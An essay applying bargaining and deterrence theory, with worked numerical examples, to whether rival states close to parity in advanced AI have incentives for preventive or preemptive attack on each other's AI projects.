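# Stability and first-strike incentives between rival powers close to parity in advanced AI

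## The question and the ideas needed to answer it

States, especially the United States and China, compete over artificial intelligence (AI), as do the companies that build the most capable systems. Strategists disagree about what happens when such rivals are close to equal in strength. Some expect them to deter each other, as the United States and the Soviet Union did once each could destroy the other with nuclear weapons. Others think that near-equality gives each rival a reason to attack before the balance shifts, if the advantage from pulling ahead is enormous. The disagreement long predates AI, and most of its vocabulary comes from the study of nuclear weapons and the causes of war.

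Two terms come from AI. *Artificial general intelligence* (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people at most cognitive tasks; some writers hold that it already exists. *Superintelligence* is AI far better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) suggest in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that it might be as far ahead of people as people are of frogs.

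### A lead of a few months

Suppose that American developers are a few months ahead of Chinese ones, roughly as they were in late 2026, and that leaders in both countries believe the country that reaches superintelligence first might dominate the other. American officials know that one good idea in a Beijing laboratory, or one theft, could erase their lead. Chinese officials fear that if the Americans reach superintelligence first, the gap may never close. Either government could keep racing, offer a deal, or try to wreck the other's data centres by hacking, sabotage or missiles. Does the narrow gap make an attack more or less likely?

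The real rivalry is messier than this case. Rendall and colleagues doubt that China is racing to superintelligence, at least judging by what its leaders do and say in public, and they think politicians may dismiss the idea as science fiction. They also find it hard to imagine either country going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over apparently harmless research, but they do not rule it out. The United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and a government might do so again if it thought a rival was about to gain a decisive advantage. Karl Mueller, in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), adds that what leaders believe about AI matters more for deterrence than how fast the technology is actually advancing. The case therefore depends mostly on its assumption about what leaders believe, which may be false.

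### What the terms mean

*Parity* means rough equality of capability, and a claim of parity has to specify what is being compared. American and Chinese models might score the same on every test while one country owned five times as many of the chips that run them. *Near-peers* are rivals so close that either could plausibly overtake the other. A *lead* is the distance between rivals, usually measured in time. A developer has a four-month lead if its January model is as good as the one its competitor finishes in May. AI is much harder to count than planes or missiles, so two governments may well disagree about how it affects the balance of power between them, as Rendall and colleagues warn.

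A *window* is a period in which a state is stronger, or less vulnerable, than it expects to be afterwards. For example, Gerson's *The Origins of Strategic Stability* quotes a November 1950 estimate by the US Central Intelligence Agency that Soviet strength relative to the Western powers would peak around 1952, and that Soviet leaders might choose that moment to provoke a war.

A closing window creates the motive for *preventive attack*, which means striking now because the attacker expects the balance to be worse later. The usual example is Israel's bombing of Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, before Iraq had any nuclear weapon. *Preemptive attack* means striking because the attacker believes the other side is about to strike, as Israel did against Egypt in June 1967. A preemptive war may be lawful, as Mueller notes, but a merely preventive one usually is not.

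People often confuse preemption with prevention. The strategist Colin Gray argued in a monograph on the subject that the American quarrel over "preemption" in the 2000s was really about prevention. Writers on AI have the same trouble. In his paper for the same collection, the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage uses "preemptive war" to mean an attack intended to stop a rival from acquiring dangerous AI, which is prevention. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), which presents a mathematical model of two competing states, uses "Preemption" for a world in which both race for fear of the other's first-mover advantage and neither attacks. An attack on a data centre to halt a training run is preventive, unless the attacker thinks the other side is about to strike.

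Whether a state gains by preempting depends heavily on the weapons. *First-strike advantage* is the gain from attacking first instead of being attacked first. It was large in the early 1950s, when American bombers stood close together on their airfields, next to the fuel tanks, and a few bombs could have destroyed many of them. Most of that gain disappears when the other state has *second-strike capability*, meaning forces able to survive an attack and retaliate with unacceptable damage. The political scientist James Fearon, also writing in the collection, gives the example of North Korea, which has less than half of South Korea's population and 7 per cent of that of the United States. Its nuclear weapons still make it quite secure against invasion, provided that enough of them would survive a first strike. North Korea can therefore deter an American invasion without being near parity with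 the United States in anything. When both sides have second-strike capability, they are in a state of *mutual vulnerability*, also called mutual assured destruction, as the two superpowers were in the later Cold War.

*Crisis stability* is the absence of pressure on either side to strike first during a confrontation. The idea goes back to the economist Thomas Schelling, who pointed out in 1960 that the fear of being attacked first can itself push a state to attack first. Acton (2013), in *Reclaiming Strategic Stability*, describes several cases in which states felt this pressure but did not strike. In one, during a border crisis with the Soviet Union in October 1969, the Chinese defence minister Lin Biao put China's nuclear forces on alert because he feared an imminent Soviet nuclear attack. Acton argues that survivable weapons are necessary for crisis stability but not sufficient. Bad advice,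 poor communication and emotion can lead a state to strike first even when the weapons on each side give it no reason to. Schelling thought that fear of surprise attack could tip an already severe conflict into war, but he did not claim that it was the main cause of war.

Arguments about AI mostly depend on the last term, *decisive strategic advantage*, which is a lead large enough to let its holder dominate all rivals. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda, it means enough military advantage "to effectively take over the world". Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang suggest in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that a country that alone possessed superintelligence might overwhelm others as the Conquistadors overwhelmed the Aztecs. Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman point out in *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) that if states can still deter each other after one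 of them has built superintelligence, then superintelligence has not given that state a decisive military advantage. The winner of the race therefore would not dominate a rival whose nuclear weapons still protected it.

### Three situations that pass for parity

"Close to parity" can describe rivals that remain level, rivals whose gap is closing, or rivals that are level now but could be separated by a sudden breakthrough. The motives to attack differ in each case, and knowing how many months one rival leads by is not enough to tell which case applies.

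If one developer stays six months ahead of its rival, its lead in relative capability can hold steady, shrink or grow, depending on how AI improves. If the capability of both doubles every six months, the leader stays twice as capable as the follower. Suppose instead that AI has a ceiling, and that each developer closes half of its remaining distance to it every six months. After one year the leader has reached 75 per cent of the ceiling and the follower 50. After three years they have reached about 98 and 97 per cent, so the lead in capability has almost disappeared even though the lag is still six months. If AI speeds up its own improvement, the first doubling might take six months and each later one half as long as the one before. The leader would then complete four doublings in a little over eleven months, before the follower had finished its first. These examples are illustrations, not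 forecasts. Nobody knows whether AI has a ceiling that rivals would reach together, and researchers dispute whether self-improvement would produce the runaway growth that some of them call an intelligence explosion.

Where parity lasts, neither side expects to be weaker next year than it is now, so neither has a motive for preventive attack. In a crisis, a side whose forces are vulnerable may still have a motive to strike preemptively.

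When a lead is shrinking, the leader has the motive to strike preventively, because its advantage will be smaller later, while the follower does best to wait. The United States was such a leader during its nuclear monopoly after 1945, and Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang recall that even Bertrand Russell, ordinarily a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union to stop its rise. The strength of the leader's motive depends on what it expects once its lead is gone. A state that expects to be overtaken has more to fear than one that expects to end up level with its rival and safe from attack, which would lose only a privilege that is hardly worth a war.

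Parity that a breakthrough could end is harder to assess, since either side may jump ahead and neither may know until late. Brundage, who worries about this case most, argues that the strategic situation in AI could change within weeks or months, whereas the Cold War rivals had years to work out ideas such as mutual assured destruction. A government that believed its rival was close to neutralising its nuclear deterrent might feel an overwhelming need to strike first, even on incomplete information. Rendall and colleagues report the obvious reply that spies may steal the breakthrough so quickly that nobody enjoys it for long. That would turn a sudden lead back into a shrinking one, but it helps only if the government that has fallen behind expects the theft to succeed in time.

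### Why equals might be safe, and why they might strike

American officials put both expectations on paper in the early 1950s. NSC-68, the 1950 policy document that shaped much early Cold War thinking, warned that Soviet leaders might be tempted into a surprise attack once they had enough bombs. Two large arsenals might then act "not as a deterrent, but as an incitement to war". NSC-162/2, a policy paper from October 1953, instead predicted a stalemate in which neither country would want to start a general war once both had plenty of bombs and the means to deliver them. But it added that Soviet leaders might still attack if they thought surprise could destroy the American capacity to retaliate.

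Attacks and sabotage should become rarer as rivals draw level if equals deter each other, provided each can still hurt the other badly. If equals are instead tempted to strike, hostile acts should cluster around times when one side expects the ranking to change.

The two expectations conflict less than they seem to, because neither depends much on equality itself. Albert Wohlstetter, an analyst at the RAND Corporation, argued in 1959 that matching the size of the Soviet arsenal would not deter anyone. As Gerson recounts, Wohlstetter thought deterrence depended on whether American forces could survive an attack and strike back. The temptation to attack depends on expecting a change for the worse. Both conditions can hold between near-peers such as China and the United States, which both have nuclear weapons and whose ranking in AI could change. The main question is whether a lead in AI could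 let one side eliminate the other's ability to retaliate, for example by finding its submarines and mobile missile launchers. Fearon thinks this very unlikely. The fear of it might still make a government quick to strike.

War would badly harm both sides, yet they may still fail to reach a deal that avoids it. The obstacle is often a *commitment problem*, in which a deal that both sides prefer to war fails because one of them will later have the power and the motive to break it. A country ahead in AI could promise never to turn superintelligence against its rival, but once it had superintelligence, there might be no one able to hold it to that promise. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) proposes that the leading state reduce this problem by showing in advance that it would not trample others. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang instead propose Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a regime in which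 rivals deter bids for AI dominance by threatening sabotage.

### States and firms

Much of this applies poorly to companies, because they live under governments that punish arson and enforce contracts, while states can use force and no court can reliably make them keep their agreements. Mueller mentions in a footnote that AI companies might attack their commercial rivals, but he gives no example. AI companies mostly race, release products early, hire away each other's researchers, copy each other, and sue.

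A close race between firms therefore tends to do harm by making them hasty. Brundage observed in 2025 that leading AI companies were reporting outside safety tests that lasted between a few days and a few weeks, whereas two years earlier some had held finished models back for many months. He thinks better-organised testing explains only part of the change, because companies kept releasing models with faults that they knew about or could easily have found. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had also each said in their safety policies that they might relax their safeguards if competitors did so. All of this is evidence about closely matched firms, which can at worst take each other's customers, so it is of little help in predicting whether closely matched governments would bomb a data centre.

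The two rivalries are connected, however. Private companies lead the development of AI, and Sarah Kreps warns that their timelines and incentives can diverge from those of their governments, so a company's mistake might set off an escalation that no government chose. A chief executive who boasts of a breakthrough to impress investors may alarm a foreign defence ministry. Theft also connects the two rivalries, because apparent industrial espionage between firms may be one state's way of catching up with another.

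Nobody has yet watched two powers approach superintelligence side by side, so the evidence on how they would behave is indirect. Theorists can show which motives follow from which assumptions, but not whether the assumptions hold. The naval race before 1914 and the nuclear rivalry after 1945 are real examples, but each is a single case shaped by its own weapons and by luck. Statisticians can compare many wars, but only by grouping unlike ones together, and participants in laboratory crisis simulations lose very little if they guess wrong. The AI rivalry of 2025 and 2026 is the closest case, but it is short and much of it is secret, so even experts who study attacks on AI projects must judge something that has not happened.

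## Bargaining theory on why a shifting balance of power can cause war

War destroys lives, money and often part of whatever the two sides are fighting over. Both sides would have done better to agree beforehand on whatever settlement the war ends in. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, treats this waste as the central puzzle about war. An explanation of an attack must show both why the attacker expected to gain from it and why the attacker could not have got as much from a deal. Fearon accepts that irrational leaders start wars, as do leaders who do not themselves suffer from the fighting, but sets these cases aside to examine whether rational governments could still end up at war.

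Fearon imagines two players dividing $100. They can also go to war, which costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of winning the whole sum. War is therefore worth $30 to each player, and both prefer any split in the *bargaining range*, where each gets more than $30. If one player grows strong enough to win 80 per cent of the time, it holds out for $60, while the other would settle for almost nothing. The range moves but stays $40 wide, because its width equals the players' combined costs of war, whatever the odds of winning. The balance of power determines who gets the larger share, but it gives neither player a reason to fight as long as both know the odds.

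Two obstacles can still prevent a deal. One is that each side knows things about its strength or determination that it has reason to hide or exaggerate. If both players are sure of victory, each expects $80 from war and no split will satisfy both. Talking may not clear this up. Before the war of 1904, many Russians underestimated Japan's forces, and the Japanese could not correct them. The Russians would not have believed a mere claim of strength, and explaining how Japan planned to win would have helped Russia counter the plan.

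The other obstacle is the commitment problem. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, argues that theorists have relied too heavily on hidden information to explain war. In the usual models of that kind, a government that knows exactly what its adversary wants always prefers conceding to fighting, however much it must concede. But in 1939, Britain's leaders became more certain of what Hitler wanted and decided not to grant it.

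### A promise nobody can enforce

Suppose two states dispute a prize that yields 1 unit of benefit a year. A benefit next year is worth nine tenths as much as the same benefit now, so owning the prize forever is worth 10. If the leader attacks today, it wins with probability 0.7, and the winner keeps the prize forever. Fighting reduces the leader's total benefit by 1, so attacking now is worth 0.7 × 10 - 1 = 6 to the leader. By next year the rival will have caught up, and the leader's chance of winning will be 0.5 from then on.

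A deal that both would like is easy to find. If the leader kept 65 per cent of the prize every year, its share would be worth 6.5 and the rival's 3.5, while the rival could expect at most 3 from a war. But by next year a war would be worth only 5 - 1 = 4 to the leader, so the rival could cut the leader's share to 40 per cent, which is also worth 4, and the leader would accept. The rival may sincerely promise today not to do this, but no court will enforce that promise.

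The most the rival can credibly offer is the whole prize this year, which is worth 1. From next year the leader can count on 4, because it could get that much by fighting. Peace is therefore worth at most 1 + 0.9 × 4 = 4.6 in today's terms. The leader attacks because it expects more than that from fighting now.

Other numbers give other results:

| Leader's chance of winning now | Its chance from next year | Cost of war to the leader | Value of attacking now | Most that peace can offer | Result |
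|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.5 | 1 | 6 | 4.6 | Attack |
| 0.7 | 0.68 | 1 | 6 | 6.22 | Deal possible |
| 0.7 | 0.5 | 20 | -13 | 1 | Deal possible |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 4 | 4.6 | Deal possible |
| 0.5 | 0.3 | 1 | 4 | 2.8 | Attack |
| 0.9 | 0.7 | 1 | 8 | 6.4 | Attack |

Whether rivals go to war depends largely on the size of the expected shift in power and the cost of war, and little on whether they are equal. Rivals who are level and stay level can make a deal. A state attacks if it is level today and expects to fall behind, or if it is far ahead and expects to keep only a smaller lead. War has to be very costly to prevent such attacks. A war that costs 20 is not worth starting even for a side that is sure to win, but in the first row, the leader would attack at any cost below 6, which is more than half of everything at stake.

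The speed of the shift matters as much as its size. If the leader's chance still falls from 0.7 to 0.5, but by two points a year over ten years, a deal becomes possible in every year. The rival would have to leave the leader 78 per cent of the prize in the first year and slightly less in each later year, and both would prefer that to war.

Under Fearon's general condition, the declining state attacks when *δp*₂ - *p*₁ > *c*(1 - *δ*)², provided that fighting would still be worth something to it after the shift. *p*₁ is the rising state's chance of winning now, *p*₂ is its chance after the shift, *δ* is the weight on next year (0.9 here), and *c* is the declining state's cost of war. In the first row, the inequality is 0.15 > 0.01.

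In this account, the leader attacks because it fears the peace terms it would later have to accept. The motive is not fear of a later attack, and neither side misjudges the other's strength or intentions. Fearon interprets the 1991 war over Kuwait this way. Iraq was not going to invade the United States, but controlling so much oil would have given it leverage over a country that relied on oil.

Powell shows more generally that bargaining breaks down when the balance shifts more in a single round than the two sides together would save by not fighting. If both sides care about the future almost as much as the present, and war destroys a tenth of the prize, a shift of more than about 11 percentage points in one round is enough. If war destroys a quarter, the shift has to exceed 33 points, and if war destroys half or more, no shift is large enough. These thresholds are higher than the drop of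 about four and a half points needed in the worked example, mainly because in Powell's version the declining side makes the offers and keeps what both sides save by avoiding war.

Powell also shows that the same mechanism produces preemptive attacks. A state that talks instead of striking gives its adversary the chance to strike first, so its odds worsen at once. In the game with $100, suppose that striking first raises a player's chance of winning to 65 per cent, and being struck first lowers it to 35. Each player now needs at least $45 to refrain from attacking, and the bargaining range shrinks from $40 to $10. If striking first raises the chance to 75 per cent, each needs $55 and no split can satisfy both, although both would be better off if neither attacked. Fearon doubts that leaders often face such an extreme case, since countries live at peace for years with the same weapons. More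 plausibly, a first-strike advantage narrows the range and makes every other obstacle to a bargain harder to overcome.

Rivals who expect to stay level can still go to war. Powell points out that deterrence requires spending every year, and that a state may prefer one war to spending indefinitely. Suppose two equal states each hold half of a prize, a half share being worth 5, and each must spend 0.2 a year on arms to keep it. The arms cost each state 2 in total, so peace is worth 3. A war that costs 1 and rids the winner of its enemy is worth 4, which is more than peace.

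### Closing windows

Scholars wrote about closing windows before anyone modelled them this way. In 1987 Jack Levy's *Declining Power and the Preventive Motivation for War* related the strength of the motive for preventive war to four expectations: how fast the state's relative military power will decline, how far behind it will end up, how likely a later war is, and how likely the state is to win now at an acceptable cost. All of these have counterparts in the bargaining model except the likelihood of a later war, since Fearon's declining state attacks even if the alternative is permanent peace on worse terms.

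In a later paper, *Preventive War*, Levy adds considerations that the arithmetic leaves out. Leaders may expect a rapid decline to go far, and it leaves them less time to arm or find allies. A decline that looks temporary frightens them less, which in Levy's view is why Britain appeased Germany in the mid-1930s. Sudden steps are especially dangerous. For example, Japan feared what Russia could do in East Asia once the trans-Siberian railway was finished, and Israel bombed a Syrian nuclear facility in 2007. But a limited strike may not be worth the risk if the target can rebuild within a few years.

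Levy also reports Dale Copeland's argument that decline is more dangerous when two powers dominate than when there are several strong ones. With only two, the declining state has little hope of finding allies strong enough to protect it later, and less reason to fear that a third power will profit while the two exhaust each other. If the United States and China are the only serious contenders in AI, they fit the more dangerous case.

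Stephen Van Evera connects windows to military technology, arguing that when conquest is easy, windows are larger, preventive war is more tempting, and states keep their military plans more secret. But Van Evera also argues in *Causes of War* that large shifts in relative power, first-strike advantages and easy conquest are all rare today. Policymakers often believe in them anyway, and Van Evera blames that mistake for many modern wars.

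The historian A. J. P. Taylor, whom Fearon quotes, thought that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war. Levy is more careful, and can think of no war for which the preventive motive was sufficient by itself. Even Germany's fear of Russian growth in 1914 was only one cause among several. Many states have also let a rival grow stronger without attacking it, and plenty of governments seem to have shared Bismarck's view that preventive war is like "suicide for fear of death". Britain let the United States overtake it at the end of the nineteenth century, and the United States did not attack to stop the Soviet Union or China from building nuclear weapons.

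The bargaining model identifies what must go wrong for rational states to fight, but it doesn't predict when they will. *War Is in the Error Term* argues that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, so explaining why a particular crisis ended in war is rather like explaining why a coin came up heads. This is a good reason not to expect even a correct theory to forecast whether a given pair of rivals will fight.

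### The quarrel over parity

Scholars have long disagreed about whether an equal balance of power keeps the peace. Balance-of-power theorists generally hold that states are safer when power is evenly spread, because no state can count on winning a war. A. F. K. Organski and Jacek Kugler argued nearly the opposite in *The War Ledger* (1980). In their power-transition theory, peace holds when one state is clearly dominant, because weaker states would lose a war and the dominant state has no need to start one. The risk of war rises when a challenger that resents the existing order catches up with the dominant state.

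Neither view follows from the bargaining model. In that model, a state is dissatisfied if it could expect war to leave it with more than it already has, even after the war's losses. A state with half of the power and a tenth of the prize is probably dissatisfied, while a state with a tenth of both is not. Even a dissatisfied state will accept a deal if its strength is known and fairly steady. Growth towards parity is dangerous when a state's power pulls ahead of its share of the prize faster than concessions can close the gap, but the same could happen when a weak state becomes only slightly stronger.

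The theories also disagree about who attacks. Organski and Kugler focus mostly on the challenger, although a shrinking lead gives the leader more reason to attack soon. Levy thinks a narrowing gap affects the stronger state more than a rapid rise affects the challenger. Part of the disagreement is statistical and depends on how power is measured. The usual indices are based on soldiers, steel and population, so they would not capture a technological breakthrough.

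### Hidden programmes

In the worked example, the rival's strength grows by itself. Debs and Monteiro (2014), in *Known Unknowns*, object that most large and rapid shifts in power come from deliberate military investments. If the leader can see such an investment, it can threaten to attack before the investment matures. The rival can then expect at most 3 if it starts building and is attacked, but 4 if it never builds, because the leader's odds stay at 0.7 and the leader will settle for 6. The rival therefore does not build, and nobody fights. Debs and Monteiro conclude that peace prevails when investment is perfectly transparent.

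When a state can hide its investment, it may be tempted to build in secret and present the result as an accomplished fact. Its adversaries know this, so they may attack without conclusive evidence. In the example, suppose that the leader sees no programme but suspects one. If the rival gives it the whole prize this year, peace is worth 6.4 to a leader certain that there is no programme and 4.6 to one certain that there is. Attacking is worth 6, so the leader prefers to attack once it puts the chance of a hidden programme above about 22 per cent. If it attacks at 25 per cent and its estimate is sound, there is a 75 per cent chance that the rival was building nothing.

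In 2003, for example, American leaders made fear of an Iraqi nuclear weapon a main argument for invading Iraq, but the invaders found no active nuclear programme.

AI research looks more like the hidden case than the visible one. Delaney notes in *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* that satellite images can help estimate a data centre's capacity, but do not show which algorithms it runs or what the resulting models can do. Rivals' capabilities become harder to judge as developers keep their best models to themselves for longer. Spies inside the leading project could supply some of the missing information, which might make war less likely.

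### What a rising state can do

The rising state would suffer the attack, so it has a strong reason to prevent it. It could slow its rise, which can work, as the ten-year version of the example shows. Fearon observes that a rising state may even gain by limiting or giving away sources of its new strength. European powers sometimes did something similar when one of them acquired territory and let the others take compensation. But the slowdown has to be visible and hard to reverse, because otherwise the rival has only the rising state's promise not to speed up again.

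The rival could also share its gains. In the first row of the table, peace is worth 1.4 less to the leader than attack. If the rival can pay that much now, from something other than the prize, the leader has no reason to attack. Peace is worth 5.4 to the rival even after it gives up the first year's prize, so paying leaves it with 4, compared with the 3 or less that it could expect from war. Payment in advance works because the leader doesn't have to trust the rival. A promise of later payments would work only if someone could enforce it, because even after taking the whole prize this year, the leader would need a guaranteed 56 per cent of it in every later year, and the rival will be able to push that share down to 40 per cent.

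Sharing becomes harder when the thing to be shared is itself a source of power. In 1939 Stalin demanded a few small islands from Finland, apparently to protect Leningrad. The Finns refused partly because they expected him to use the islands to extract more, and a destructive war followed. According to Powell, Fearon later proved that such concessions need not lead to war if each one changes the military odds only slightly. The risk of war comes from a concession that changes the odds sharply in one step, such as giving up a mountain pass.

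Inspection can reassure a leader who wrongly suspects that a rival has a programme, and it can deter a rival from starting one, but it does not address growth that everyone can already see. The leader in the worked example knew everything an inspector could have told it and still attacked. Inspection helps most when there is also some way to stop what inspectors find. Delaney thinks that more common knowledge about AI capabilities would probably make war less likely, but warns that a country might be more alarmed by what it learns about its adversary's progress.

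### A race with one winner

Delaney fears that AI could produce the worst version of the commitment problem, since no earlier agreement would bind a country with a decisive strategic advantage. Delaney thinks a country that builds superintelligence alone would have a more than 50 per cent chance of gaining such an advantage. A reader who had studied the same question replied that the chance was less than 10 per cent, mainly because it would be so hard to disable a rival's nuclear forces reliably.

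Suppose Delaney is right and two states are equal both in war and in the race. Each holds half of the prize this year, and next year one of them will take all of it for good. A war would reduce each side's payoff by 1. Racing is worth 0.5 + 0.9 × 5 = 5 to each side and attacking is worth 4, so neither attacks. Powell's point about prizes that cannot be divided explains why. Fighting over such a prize is a lottery that destroys part of it, so both sides would do better to draw lots with the same odds, if the loser would accept the result. An even race is a way to draw lots, since it gives each side the same odds as a war without the destruction.

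However, a state may learn that it is losing the race before the outcome is settled. Once it thinks its chance of winning has fallen below a third, it will attack even if offered the whole of this year's prize. The danger therefore comes when one state learns that it is losing and can still do something about it, not when the two are level. A high enough cost of war removes this danger. In this example, a state would accept losing the race rather than attack if war would cost it 4 or more. But that assumes the loser of the race loses only the prize, and a government that expected conquest or extinction to follow would be harder to deter.

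## Deterrence theory on when equals are safe from each other

Two states that expect to stay equal have no reason to attack before the balance shifts, but they may still fight because each fears that the other will attack first. Deterrence theorists worked out in the late 1950s that the danger of this fear depends much less on whether the rivals are equal than on what would be left after an attack.

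In *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, Schelling (1980) imagines a householder who takes a gun downstairs to investigate a noise and meets an armed burglar. Both would be happy for the burglar to leave quietly. But the burglar may think the householder is about to shoot, or that the householder expects the burglar to shoot, and either may fire in self-defence even if the other was thinking only of self-defence. Schelling called this the reciprocal fear of surprise attack.

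### Waiting and striking

Suppose peace is worth 10 to each of two equal states. A state that strikes first gets 8 and its victim gets 0. If both strike at once, each gets 3. Neither wants a war, since even a successful surprise attack is worth less than peace. But if a state thinks the other will strike with probability *p*, waiting is worth 10(1 - *p*) and striking is worth 8(1 - *p*) + 3*p*, so waiting is better only when *p* is below 0.4.

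If both states instead have forces that would survive an attack and hit back, striking first is worth only 4, because the attacker suffers retaliation. Being struck first is worth 2, because the victim still has its weapons, and a simultaneous strike is also worth 2. Waiting is now better unless an attack is certain. Even a government that is 90 per cent sure of an attack can expect 2.8 from waiting and 2.2 from striking. The two states are equal in both versions of the game, but a moderate suspicion gives them a reason to attack only in the first.

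Schelling found that fear of attack does not build up gradually between calculating players. He gave each side a known chance of attacking irrationally or by accident, to test whether each side's fear would feed on the other's until a slight suspicion made war almost certain. If each side in the first game has a 20 per cent chance of attacking by mistake, waiting is worth 8 and striking 7, so both wait and the chance stays at 20 per cent. If one side's chance is 50 per cent, the other strikes to forestall it. The side with the 50 per cent chance foresees this and strikes too, so war is certain.

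Fear does build up when people shoot out of nervousness or rely on imperfect warnings. A radar operator may mistake a seagull for a bomber, or the reverse, and guarding against one error usually makes the other more likely. A worried government will demand less evidence before it launches, which makes a mistaken launch more likely and worries its rival. If each side's chance of attacking by mistake is 5 per cent plus half of the other's chance, both chances settle at 10 per cent. If it is 5 per cent plus nine tenths of the other's, both climb towards 50 per cent, and once they pass 40 per cent both sides prefer to strike deliberately.

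In such situations a state can gain by making its own surprise attack less effective. In the earlier example, one rival had a 50 per cent chance of attacking by mistake, which led both sides to strike and get 3. If the other state's surprise attack were worth 6 instead of 8, that state would wait, because waiting would be worth 5 and striking only 4.5. The rival would then have no reason to attack on purpose, and both would expect more than 3. Schelling suggested for similar reasons that the richer of two enemies might pay to improve the other's warning system.

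### Forces that survive

Wohlstetter (1958) argued in *The Delicate Balance of Terror* that one nuclear power could still attack another, which many people in the 1950s assumed was impossible. The journalist Richard Rovere had written that ten hydrogen bombs and ten obsolete bombers would be enough to deter a Soviet Union with ten thousand missiles. Wohlstetter replied that a bomber facing an attack of that size would have about one chance in a million of surviving, even in a strong shelter far from the other nine. Matching the enemy's missile numbers would not solve the problem either, because one old bomb could destroy many new missiles on the ground.

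According to Wohlstetter, a retaliatory force has to clear six hurdles. It must operate in peacetime at a bearable cost and without accidents, survive the attack, receive the order to retaliate, reach enemy territory, get past the defences there, and destroy targets that may be well sheltered. If a force loses a fifth of its remaining weapons at each of the last five hurdles, only about a third of them destroy their targets. Schelling concluded that 200 bombers safe from attack may be worth as much as 2,000 that each have a one in ten chance of surviving.

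Two equal arsenals can therefore be very safe or very dangerous. Suppose each state has 1,000 warheads, each with an 80 per cent chance of destroying the missile it targets, and the victim does not launch before the attacker's warheads land. If every missile carries one warhead, the attacker must fire its whole arsenal to target all of the victim's missiles. On average it destroys 800, which leaves the victim with 200 missiles and the attacker with none.

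If every missile carries ten warheads, each state has only 100 missiles. The attacker can fire 20 of them to put two warheads on each enemy missile, which then has a 4 per cent chance of surviving. The victim keeps about four missiles with 40 warheads, and the attacker keeps 80 missiles with 800. Forty warheads could still destroy forty cities, so the attack might be irrational. But the victim's government would know that it had to fire early or lose almost all its missiles.

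The size of the arsenals matters too. Schelling supposed that a state needs 100 surviving missiles to deter an attack, and that each attacking missile has an even chance of destroying one. An attacker then needs just over 200 missiles to leave a rival with fewer than 100 out of 200, more than 800 if the rival has 400, and more than 2,400 if it has 800. Parity at 200 missiles is therefore precarious, because a state could gain this ability by hiding a few extra, whereas at 800 it would have to more than triple its force. Schelling thought the calculation too simplified to justify an arms race, but it shows that rivals who disarm together are not always safer, at least until they have very few missiles left.

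Much of this arithmetic does not apply to missiles hidden at sea, because the attacker does not know where to aim. Schelling wrote that the US Navy had to search for ways to detect submarines while hoping that no such ways existed.

### Arms that frighten others

Even peaceful states may arm against each other. In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, Jervis (1978) explains that many of the steps a state takes to protect itself make other states less safe, a problem known as the *security dilemma*. The other states cannot be sure of that state's intentions, and a later government there may have worse ones.

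Jervis thinks its severity depends on two things: whether attacking is easier than defending, and whether weapons for defence differ from weapons for attack. If a state can offset $2 of its rival's new arms with $1 of its own, a $100 increase by one side calls for $50 from the other, then $25, and the race dies out. If it needs $2 to offset $1, each response is twice the last. Jervis combines the two conditions into four situations, each with a nuclear version:

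| | Attack has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Weapons for attack and defence look alike** | Most dangerous: vulnerable missiles aimed at each other | Arming causes alarm, but both sides can be fairly secure: well-protected missiles with one warhead each |
| **Weapons for attack and defence differ** | Peaceful states can recognise each other, but aggression may pay: missile submarines that the enemy can find | Safest: missile submarines that the enemy cannot find |

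No country could defend itself against a large nuclear attack, but Jervis argues that a secure ability to retaliate has much the same effect as a strong defence. Both sides can have this ability at once, and neither has to match every addition to the other's arsenal. Missile defences around cities, though defensive in the usual sense, threaten the other side because a state that could protect its people from retaliation would be free to attack. Land-based missiles with several accurate warheads threaten the other side's missiles, and Jervis warned that relying on them could bring back strong incentives to strike first.

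Equality may still matter because leaders think it does. If both governments believe that a larger arsenal shows greater resolve, the one with more missiles may stand firm in a dispute and the other may back down, even though each could destroy the other. Jervis thought the weaker side could remove much of this advantage by convincing its rival that it did not take the numbers seriously.

Trager (2024), in *The Offense Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy*, argues that states fare worst when attack is neither very easy nor very hard, whereas Jervis's scheme implies that the world gets worse as attack becomes easier. In that middle range, states need expensive forces to deter attack, and the wars that do occur are long and destructive. When attack is very easy, wars are more likely but tend to be quicker and smaller. A war between nuclear powers, however, could be quick and still be large.

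### When each side is unsure of the other

Schelling's calculating players knew exactly how likely the other was to attack by mistake and what it stood to gain. Chassang and Padro i Miquel drop this assumption in *Conflict and Deterrence under Strategic Risk* (working paper 2008, journal article 2010). In their model, each government makes a very accurate estimate of what peace is worth but doesn't know the other's estimate.

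In the first game, any government that thinks peace is worth less than 8 strikes, because a surprise attack is worth more. A government whose estimate is just above 8 thinks its rival's is about as likely to be below 8 as above it. Waiting is then worth about 4 and striking 5.5, so this government strikes as well. The same reasoning leads a government with a slightly higher estimate to strike, and so on up to an estimate of 11. Peace in the game is worth only 10, so it collapses, even though both governments estimate its value almost perfectly and would rather have peace.

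With equal states, peace survives this kind of doubt only if waiting is best even against a rival that is as likely as not to attack. The first game fails because waiting stops being best at 40 per cent, and the game with secure retaliation passes easily. More weapons can push a pair of rivals either way, as in this example, where peace is always worth 10:

| Weapons on each side | Strike first | Both strike | Suffer the first blow | Waiting is best if the chance of attack is below | Does peace survive doubt? |
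|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few | 8.5 | 5 | 4 | 60% | Yes |
| More | 8 | 3 | 0 | 40% | No |
| Enough to destroy both | 1 | -1 | -1 | 100% | Yes |

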